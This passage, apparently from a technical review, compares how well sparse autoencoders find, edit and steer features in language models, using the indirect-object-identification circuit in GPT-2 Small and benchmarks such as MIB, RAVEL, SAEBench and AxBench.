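They trained one SAE for each layer of GPT-2 Small, on the concatenated outputs of all 12 heads. Each activation therefore has 12 × 64 = 768 coordinates, and a single latent can represent something that several heads write together. Separate SAEs for each head, as in the tests described so far, would have to split that information across several latents. Each latent's decoder vector has one slice per head, and the norm of each slice indicates how much that head contributes.

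The SAE for layer 5 had about 20 latents active at a time and recovered 85% of the loss relative to zero ablation. The researchers could interpret 80% of a random sample of 30 latents. They also checked that the reconstructions for layers 5 and 6, which contain the induction heads, preserved the model's ability to do the task on IOI prompts.

They then wrote the layer 5 output as a sum of latents plus the reconstruction error, set one latent at a time to zero, and measured the logit difference. Zeroing each of three latents caused a notable drop. All three appeared to be active on repeated words that had earlier appeared just before or just after "and". They therefore hypothesized that the heads record whether the repeated name first appeared before "and" or after it, as John does in "Mary and John".

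Kissane and colleagues tested this without using the SAEs. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6, at the second mention of the repeated name, with those from an altered prompt. In one version, they changed both names, added a sentence such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and put filler text between the two mentions. Only the side of "and" stayed the same. In the other version, they changed "and" to "alongside" and nothing else. Their score for each version is

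$$\text{share preserved}=\frac{L_{\text{altered}}-L_{\text{zero}}}{L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the average logit difference after setting these outputs to zero. The first version preserved 93% of the logit difference, even though almost everything about the prompt had changed. The second preserved only 43%.

This corrects the earlier description of the signal as the distance between the two mentions. That was a reasonable guess, but the signal remained when Kissane and colleagues changed the distance. The supervised Pos vectors could not have revealed the mistake, because in the standard templates the repeated name follows "and" in the same prompts that the other descriptions of Pos pick out.

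Kissane and colleagues go further and propose that the side of "and" is the whole position signal. The evidence for this is weaker, because removing "and" still leaves as much as 43%. Part of that may come from the scale, since zeroing the outputs also removes the information that a name was repeated, which both altered prompts keep. If the logit difference were 3.0 normally, 0 after zeroing, and 1.0 when the heads' outputs carried the repetition but not its place, an alteration that destroyed all the position information would still preserve 33%. "Alongside" is also only one replacement, and it changes the grammar of the sentence. Trying several other connecting words would show whether the heads respond to "and" itself or to any phrase that joins two names.

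The same SAEs may also explain why the circuit uses induction head 5.5 but not 5.1, the other induction head in layer 5. The latents most associated with 5.1 were active when a sequence of at least two words was repeated. Kissane and colleagues checked this on random tokens. When only one token was repeated, 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the token that had followed the first occurrence, compared with 0.7 for 5.5. With longer repetitions, the share for 5.1 rose above 0.7. An IOI prompt usually repeats only the name, which is enough for 5.5 but not for 5.1.

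In all of this work, researchers used the latents to form hypotheses, which they then tested with ordinary experiments on the model. An SAE can be useful in this way even if its latents are incomplete or split a concept awkwardly, because the evidence for the conclusion comes from the experiments.

### Finding the circuit from latents

Another approach is to build a circuit out of latents and check whether it leads back to the known attention heads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) does this for GPT-2 Small using hierarchical attribution. It compares prompts that begin "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", isolates the latents that matter for the answer, and traces the attention between positions back to earlier latents.

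The latents fell into groups that match the main classes of head. Name-mover latents corresponded to heads 9.6 and 9.9, and induction latents to 5.5 and 6.9, all of which are in the published circuit. "Association" latents corresponded to the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10. Wang and colleagues had listed all of these except 7.6. Kissane and colleagues note that this study also found latents related to "and", although it did not test their role by intervening on the model.

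The agreement is encouraging because the SAEs were trained without information about the circuit. But it covers only one pair of prompts, while the published circuit is an average over many. The disagreement about head 7.6 could come from an error in either account, or the head could matter in these sentences and have little effect elsewhere.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses latents only to identify which heads belong to a circuit. It turns the SAE's activations into discrete codes, then uses which codes occur, and which occur together, to identify heads and the connections between them. The paper reports very good results, and its tests include IOI.

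A method of this kind can recover the right heads even if its latents are useless for anything else. The codes only need to differ when a head is doing its part of the task, which doesn't require a separate latent for the IO name or any latent with a readable meaning. Scores against the published list of heads are also only as reliable as that list. A method that returned the 13-head version of the circuit would miss half of the 26 heads, even though the smaller circuit is more faithful.

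### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each of these groups chose its own model, location and score, so their results can't be ranked against one another. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, to compare methods on the same tasks, including IOI. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes its two tracks.

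MIB's first track tests methods for finding circuits. A submission contains either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component, which can be used to build circuits of any size. MIB measures how faithful the circuit is at each size and scores the method by the area under the resulting curve. Methods score higher if they find the most important components first, and the score doesn't depend on where a researcher stops adding heads. The best methods in this track were attribution, which estimates each component's effect on the output, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep.

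The second track, causal variable localisation, compares dictionaries with other methods. A causal variable is one step in a hypothesis about how the model gets its answer. In IOI, a natural candidate is the position of the repeated name, which the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. A submission specifies a location in the model and supplies a featurizer, a function that converts the activation there into features and back. The featurizer can be an SAE, PCA, or a set of directions learned from labelled examples, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), or it can leave the raw coordinates unchanged.

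The test is an interchange intervention. It replaces the values of the features assigned to the variable with their values from a counterfactual run, leaves the other features unchanged, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the model on it. The featurizer does well if the model's behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.

The invented vectors from earlier sections show what a good featurizer adds. Mary is (2, 1), Mike is (−2, −1), ABB is (0, 2) and BAB is (0, −2). The original prompt has Mary and ABB, so its activation is (2, 3). The counterfactual has Mike and BAB, so its activation is (−2, −3). Changing the order but keeping the name should give Mary and BAB, which is (2, −1).

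| Features exchanged | Resulting activation |
|---|---|
| Second raw coordinate | (2, −3) |
| Both raw coordinates | (−2, −3) |
| The vector for ABB, in a dictionary with separate names and orders | (2, −1) |
| The only active vector, in a dictionary with one vector per combination | (−2, −3) |

Exchanging the second coordinate overshoots because that coordinate also holds part of the name, and exchanging both changes the name completely. Only the dictionary that separates the two attributes gives the right answer, so an SAE that had learned such a dictionary should do better here than the raw coordinates. But if the test measures only which name the model chooses, the overshoot in the first row may not affect the result, and the two could score the same.

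MIB's main finding about features is that supervised methods produced better features than the raw coordinates, but SAEs did not. This finding covers the benchmark's tasks as a whole, so it is weaker evidence about IOI than a result for IOI alone would be.

The SAEs' worse performance than supervised methods is the less worrying part of the result. DAS trains its directions on labelled prompts to produce the change in behaviour that the test measures, while SAEs are trained without labels. The MLP experiment on IOI also showed that directions found by training like that of DAS need not be ones the model uses.

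The tie with raw coordinates is harder to excuse, because SAEs are meant to improve on them. But a decent SAE could fail to win for two reasons. The first is reconstruction error. Raw coordinates, principal components and DAS directions can each represent the whole activation, so exchanging all of them transfers everything. Exchanging SAE latents leaves the reconstruction error at its original value, so any part of the position signal in that error is not transferred. The second is the number of features exchanged. Huben and colleagues found that a few SAE latents could achieve the same effect as many principal components. A score that ignores the number of features doesn't measure this advantage, so a large set of raw coordinates can do as well as a handful of latents. Neither point makes an SAE better for someone who wants the most reliable edit, but they matter to someone who wants to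 read which features changed, since three latents are much easier to check than 300 coordinates.

Another difference is that Makelov and colleagues find the right answer by patching in the true counterfactual activation and observing what the model does, whereas MIB's interchange interventions take it from the hypothesis. These answers can differ. For example, the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the S-inhibition heads predicts a logit difference of −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32 when the position is reversed and the name is unchanged, but they measured −0.99 when they patched in real activations with that combination. A perfect featurizer would reproduce −0.99 and so score worse against the formula, though it would pass any test that checked only whether the model now prefers John. A poor score in an interchange test can therefore mean that the features are bad or that the hypothesis is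 slightly wrong. The advantage of using the hypothesis is that it can give predictions for prompts that differ in several attributes at once, where patching the whole activation changes too much.

### Later gains from non-linear featurizers

According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the substantial improvements in the competition's second track came from featurizers that used non-linear functions or small neural networks in training.

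Such featurizers can detect an attribute even if all its values have the same average activation, which makes its supervised features zero. SAEs fall in between, because their encoder is non-linear but their decoder can only add vectors.

But a flexible featurizer can also compute variables that the model has not yet computed. For example, a location might store the first name and the repeated name separately, before any head has compared them. A small network could compare the two and output a feature that means "the repeated name came first". Changing this feature and converting back would rewrite one of the stored names, and the model would then respond as the hypothesis predicts. The method would score very well even though, at that location, the variable existed only in the featurizer. An SAE is less likely to do this because it is trained only to reconstruct activations sparsely. So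 higher scores for non-linear methods are not directly comparable with SAE scores as evidence about what the model represents.

### Why the verdicts differ

The table sets out the main protocols. Every SAE in it comes from general text unless the table says otherwise.

| Experiment | Model and place | What changes | Score | Comparison | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makelov and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, activations of single heads, edited in groups | A few latents, chosen for each prompt | Same top token as after the true patch | Supervised features | Close to supervised features for gated and topK SAEs trained on IOI; poor for vanilla SAEs trained on general text |
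| Huben and colleagues | Pythia-410M, residual stream, all tokens | A growing set of latents, the same for all prompts | KL divergence from the counterfactual output | PCA and a non-sparse dictionary | Fewer features and smaller edits needed |
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 | Single latents, then whole outputs | Change in logit difference | Altered prompts | Led to a better account of the position signal |
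| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | Several models and tasks | Features assigned to one variable | Behaviour predicted by a hypothesis | Raw coordinates, PCA and supervised methods | No better than raw coordinates |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compare SAEs with different baselines. An SAE can need fewer features than PCA and still edit less accurately than supervised vectors, so the findings of Huben and colleagues and the first results of Makelov and colleagues could both hold for the same SAE.

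The tests also differ in how much of the dictionary has to be useful. Kissane and colleagues needed only three informative latents in one layer, and their conclusion would have held even if the rest of the dictionary had been useless for IOI. An editing test needs suitable latents for every name and both orders, at every head in the group, and one badly trained SAE can spoil the edit. This is probably why SAEs trained on general text look helpful in one study and poor in the other.

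Results also depend on how much effort researchers put into the experiments. The follow-up *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* points out that the original evaluations by Makelov and colleagues were mostly exploratory. Better training changed the conclusion about task SAEs, so results for a single set of SAEs, including those in MIB, may understate what the method can do.

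The remaining direct contradiction is between SAEs' advantage over PCA in Pythia and their tie with raw coordinates in MIB. Running one SAE through both tests would help resolve it. The layer 5 SAE from Kissane and colleagues is a good candidate because its three "and" latents have a known role. A researcher could exchange those latents between an ABB and a BAB prompt, do the same with three principal components, three raw coordinates and the supervised Pos vectors at the same place, and compare each result with the true patch. Repeating this with 10, 30 and 100 features would show whether SAEs lose their advantage as the limit on edit size rises, as the Pythia results suggest they should.

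## Whether results on IOI carry over to other tasks and models

IOI is an unusually favourable task for dictionary features. Its attributes are on or off and vary almost independently, its names are one token long, and its prompts follow a few fixed templates. GPT-2 Small is a small model from 2019, and Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit it uses for the task.

Few other tasks have all these advantages. A researcher can put almost any two names into an IOI prompt in either order. In a task about cities, however, a researcher can't vary country and continent independently, because no city is in both Japan and Europe.

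### The cost of a new task

To build supervised features for a new task, a researcher has to find attributes the model uses without relying on an SAE to suggest them. Makelov and colleagues concede that this may take substantial effort, which grows with the complexity of the task and the number of attributes, but they don't estimate how long it would take.

They suggest saving effort by testing only the most important attributes at a single place in the model, although this tests less of the task. They tried this approach on two other tasks.

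### Greater-than

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1712 to the year 17" and should continue with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had mapped a circuit for this task. Makelov and colleagues used vanilla SAEs trained on prompts from the task to edit the outputs of seven attention heads. With these edits, they tried to change the starting year, which ranged from 1701 to 1720.

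Exchanging as few as two latents made the model's prediction match the counterfactual one 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no intervention. On a scale where 0 is no intervention and 1 is perfect agreement, this is (90 − 38)/(100 − 38), or 0.84.

This result is surprisingly good for vanilla SAEs, which edited IOI poorly, but greater-than is an easier test. Apart from the year, only the noun varies, and the researchers didn't check whether the edit preserves it. An edit could therefore pass by replacing nearly everything the SAE represents about the prompt, and the results do not include edit magnitudes. The researchers also scored the answers as a binary classification, whereas an IO edit has to produce one particular name. They compared the edits with true patches but not with supervised features, so the result shows that two latents can control the year, but not how well they separate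 it from anything else.

### The "both" task

The second extension uses a four-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. In each prompt, a child loves an animal and a sport, and the prompt ends with an unfinished sentence such as "So Lily really loved both". The model can continue with either the animal or the sport, for example "cats and football". Makelov and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts from 25 names, 6 kinds of animal and 9 sports.

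Two continuations are correct, an animal and a sport, so each is scored separately. The model gets the animal right if the correct animal's logit is higher than those of the other five animals, even if a sport's logit is higher still. Without edits, the model was correct on 75.9% of animals and 85.5% of sports.

They edited the residual stream at the word "both" in the last layer. When they patched in the activation from a prompt with a different animal, the model ranked the new animal first 77.1% of the time, and its accuracy on the sport barely changed. Edits with supervised features did almost as well, with 73% for the new animal and 82.8% for the original sport.

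The topK SAEs for this task were trained on the same stories as the model, with 32 or 64 active latents. Changing two, four, six or eight latents left the other attribute almost intact, but changed the target attribute less than editing the supervised features did.

One reason may be the limit on how many latents an edit can change. Eight latents are at most a quarter of those active, and two can be as little as 1/32, whereas the topK SAEs that edited IOI well had only three active latents. Those SAEs were also trained only on IOI prompts, so the training data could be responsible too. Training an SAE with 32 active latents on only the animal and sport prompts would help separate these explanations.

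### Facts that depend on one another

Factual knowledge is a harder test of whether features separate one attribute from another. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark from attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To change which continent the model places Paris in, they run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copy the features for "continent" into a prompt about Paris. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

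The Cause score is the share of edits that change the intended attribute, and the Iso score is the share of tests in which another attribute stays the same. The benchmark averages them:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

The table gives percentage scores for Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta. "New entities" are cities, people or objects absent from the training set, and "new prompts" use new templates.

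| Features exchanged | Information used to choose them | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Attribute labels | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | Attribute labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | Correct answers after an edit | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS directions | Correct answers after an edit | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS directions, also trained to preserve other attributes | Correct answers after an edit | 60.1 | 65.6 |

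The SAE did better than principal components but worse than selected neurons. The comparison with neurons is somewhat unfair to the SAE, because Huang and colleagues chose the neurons by training on the results of edits but chose the latents with a classifier that only predicted the attribute from them. They also converted the edited latents straight back into an activation, which discards the SAE's reconstruction error, whereas the IOI edits keep it.

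Even the best method reached only 65.6%. Part of the difficulty may come from the model. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent were easier to separate. If a model derives the language from the country, an edit to the country should also change the language, and that change doesn't mean the dictionary has failed. On IOI, the circuit is some evidence that the attributes match the model's computation.

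Results also depend on the layer. For the best method, the Iso score for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best result because they had no circuit they could use to choose one.

### The closest parallel in GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran a smaller version of this test on the same model that the IOI work used. They kept 40 cities that had one-token names and whose country and continent the model knew. They tested four public SAEs trained on general text: a topK SAE from OpenAI, a standard SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two SAEs from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that were also trained to preserve the model's output.

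For each set of features, they trained a mask to select which ones to exchange, using the correct answers after an edit. This time, the SAEs therefore had the same supervision as the neurons. The table shows the layer 1 results for trying to change the country while keeping the continent.

| Features | Correct country | Correct continent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% |
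| DAS directions | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% |
| Apollo SAE, output loss only | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Apollo SAE, with a further loss on later layers | 86% | 33% | 59% |

The OpenAI SAE matched the neurons, much as SAEs tied with raw coordinates in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but neither separated country from continent well. Copying the whole activation from one city to another would also change the country, but it would keep the continent only when both cities are on the same continent. The neuron mask came close to copying the whole activation, since it exchanged 89% of the neurons. The SAE mask exchanged about 71% of the active latents. When Chaudhary and Geiger tried to change the continent and keep the country, the OpenAI SAE kept the right country in 97% of cases but gave the intended continent in only 49%.

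Reconstruction quality doesn't explain this failure. With the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction in place and no edit, the model still got 95% of the facts right. With one of the Apollo reconstructions, it got only 1% right, yet edits with the same SAE gave the right country 86% of the time. Those two Apollo numbers are hard to reconcile, so the ranking of the weaker SAEs deserves some caution.

DAS shows that a linear method can make both edits, but its results may set too high a standard for a dictionary. The training and test sets contained the same 40 cities, and the activation has 768 coordinates, so a learned rotation could easily fit individual cities. DAS can also find directions that the model doesn't normally use. Still, the gap of more than 20 points is large enough that these SAEs probably missed real structure.

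### SAEBench and its concept-removal tests

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven architectures on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, and compared them on eight measures, including a version of RAVEL.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, were slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. But they were much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. This agrees with the IOI finding that an SAE's reconstruction score is a poor guide to how well it supports edits. In the same study, simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks.

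Two of the measures test whether a few latents contain all the information about a concept. They set latents to zero because changing a few strong latents can redirect the model even if other latents still carry the old information.

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that predicts profession but has learned from data in which, say, all the doctors are men. The researcher removes the latents most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
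- Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each profession. The researcher removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether the others still work.

These tests turned out to be unreliable, which limits their use as a complement to the IOI edits. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on one unchanged SAE, with different random seeds. When targeted probe perturbation removed 50 latents, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. Two single runs would have to differ by about 0.083, almost the whole average score, for the difference to be meaningful. For the RAVEL score, which averaged 0.706, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

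With 500 latents removed, both concept-removal scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse. Chanin also trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. When the test removed many latents, SAEs with higher true quality scored lower on spurious correlation removal.

The RAVEL results are therefore better evidence for Matryoshka SAEs than the concept-removal results. But Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features, because the test needs a real language model, so its scores may be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

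Small differences between SAEs are hard to detect with nearly all of these tests. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants three times each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven were basic reconstruction scores. It would also take several training runs to confirm a small gap on IOI between two good designs, such as gated and topK SAEs.

### Steering on AxBench

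AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in 2025, tests a looser kind of control called steering. The aim is to make a chat model bring a topic, such as baseball, into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

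$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so good prose cannot make up for a missing topic. In the original results, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model to include the topic worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that those results came from badly chosen latents. They matched latents to the topic tags that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A latent matched a tag if the posts in which it was often active were largely the same as the posts with that tag, as measured by an adjusted F1 score. They discarded rare tags, as well as latents predicted to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. The original benchmark used one steering strength for all latents, but they chose one of 20 strengths for each pair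 and scored it on answers they had not used to choose it.

For several of the forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these changes scored close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Steering still did worse than prompting.

The result is encouraging, but because only the 50 best pairs were kept, it shows only that some latents steer well. The original benchmark tested whether an SAE has a good latent for a topic chosen in advance. The LoRA score is also not directly comparable, because it came from the original benchmark and that benchmark's own concepts.

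Another objection is that simple tags such as "baseball" are easier to steer towards than the original labels. Prompting also improved with the new tags, which supports this. However, Jørgensen and Hansen found that latents narrowed the gap with prompting and scored almost as high on the concept rating alone. Easier tags alone would not close that gap, so better selection probably helped.

They also found that less sparse SAEs steered about as well as sparser ones, whereas sparser SAEs tended to edit better on IOI. This may be because steering only has to add a topic, while an IOI edit also has to remove the old name, which is harder when the name is spread across many latents.

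### Features that predict behaviour and features that change it

Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents mainly by when they were active, and the latents usually had the effects their labels suggested. Dropping the filter for predicted effect made only a modest difference. Other work from 2026 found a much weaker connection between when a latent is active and what effect it has.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied latents in four language model and SAE pairs, using models from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with 34.9% probability. Removing the latent that best predicted this behaviour barely changed the probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much.

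They recommend estimating an edit's effect from the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. For an edit $\Delta$ and an output $F$, such as the log-probability of the answer, the estimate is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta \cdot \nabla F\big]$$

Suppose the gradient is (0.1, 3). Removing a latent that contributes (2, 0) changes the activation by (−2, 0), with an estimated effect of −0.2. Removing one that contributes (0, 0.5) has an estimated effect of −1.5. The second latent's contribution is four times smaller, but removing it has a larger estimated effect because the model is more sensitive to changes in its direction. Correlations between latents and answers can't reveal this sensitivity if ordinary prompts never vary the activation in that direction.

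When removing a single latent changed the output, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. A regression of the output on the latent's activity was right in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than guessing, perhaps partly because the regression can predict that the output won't change. It uses only the latent's activity at the last token, so it misses latents that are active elsewhere in the prompt.

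This gap between prediction and control also appeared on IOI, where choosing latents by F1 score generally gave worse edits than choosing them by closeness to the counterfactual activation. Makelov and colleagues mention another natural option, choosing latents by their effect on the logit difference, and the results of Guo and colleagues are a good reason to try it.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a more severe failure in medical triage. They tested the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, and it detected only 65 of the hazards. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The researchers also found 3,695 SAE latents associated with hazards. Setting the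 top 20 to their average strength on the detected hazards corrected none of the 79 misses, and neither did doubling that strength.

The SAE was probably too poor to support a general conclusion. Basu and colleagues trained its 16,384 latents on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per latent. An average of 1,455 latents were active on each token, so changing 20 of them affected very little. The edits also made none of the 65 correct answers wrong, which suggests they were too weak to do anything. A steering vector computed directly from the activations did better, correcting 19 misses and making four correct answers wrong.

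The probe's score overstates how clearly the model represents hazards, because 132 of the 144 hazards came from cases written by a physician, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of the text would score about 83%. The model may still represent hazards well.

A latent's effect can also change with the strength of the edit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in a small Qwen chat model. The texts that activated it most suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model disclaimed being a person or having feelings in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the latent eventually lowered this to zero. At a moderate strength, the model sometimes answered like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority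 of those answers were fully coherent. They found a clearer switch of this kind in Gemma 2 2B.

They also suppressed three latents that seemed to affect similar content. Suppressing one at a time left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at once filled some of them with placeholder text. This resembles how backup name movers compensate in IOI. Large random changes to the activations rarely produced the same placeholder text, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the effect.

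IOI edits avoid most of this problem because they take each latent's strength from a real prompt. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about the effects of raising a latent above its normal range, as steering often does.

### Which IOI findings recur

The table compares the main IOI findings with the evidence from these other tasks.

| Finding on IOI | Evidence elsewhere | Agreement |
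|---|---|---|
| SAEs trained on general text edit worse than supervised features | The "both" task; country and continent in GPT-2 Small | Good |
| Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee separate attributes | OpenAI's SAE on cities; Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench | Good |
| Latents that match a label are not always the best ones to edit | Gradient tests in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | Good, although labels worked well for selected topics on AxBench |
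| TopK SAEs edit better than vanilla SAEs | Cities in GPT-2 Small | Partial, since the public SAEs differ in other ways |
| Sparser SAEs edit better | Steering on AxBench | Not repeated |
| Gated and topK SAEs trained on the task come close to supervised features | No direct test; greater-than used vanilla SAEs and no supervised features | Untested |
| SAEs miss the S names and split Pos in head 10.0 | Toy models only | Untested in another real task |

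The most favourable IOI result is therefore one of the least tested. A good next step would be to train topK SAEs only on prompts about cities and compare them with supervised features for country and continent. The supervised features would have to be computed by least squares, because country and continent are correlated. If the SAEs still came close to the supervised features, their success on IOI would not depend on having independent attributes.

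Templates are harder to avoid. Makelov and colleagues admit that the greater-than and "both" tasks are still contrived, and RAVEL also relies on prompts with a known correct answer. For open-ended tasks, Makelov and colleagues suggest starting from methods that generate vectors for many concepts automatically. But these vectors would first have to pass the same tests as the IOI features. Those tests need counterfactual prompts, which are difficult to write when a concept can appear anywhere in a text.

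Several of these studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2 Small, but none of them repeated the full set of IOI tests on those models. A larger model may complete the same sentence by a different mechanism, so researchers would have to check the circuit again before using IO, S and Pos as the standard.
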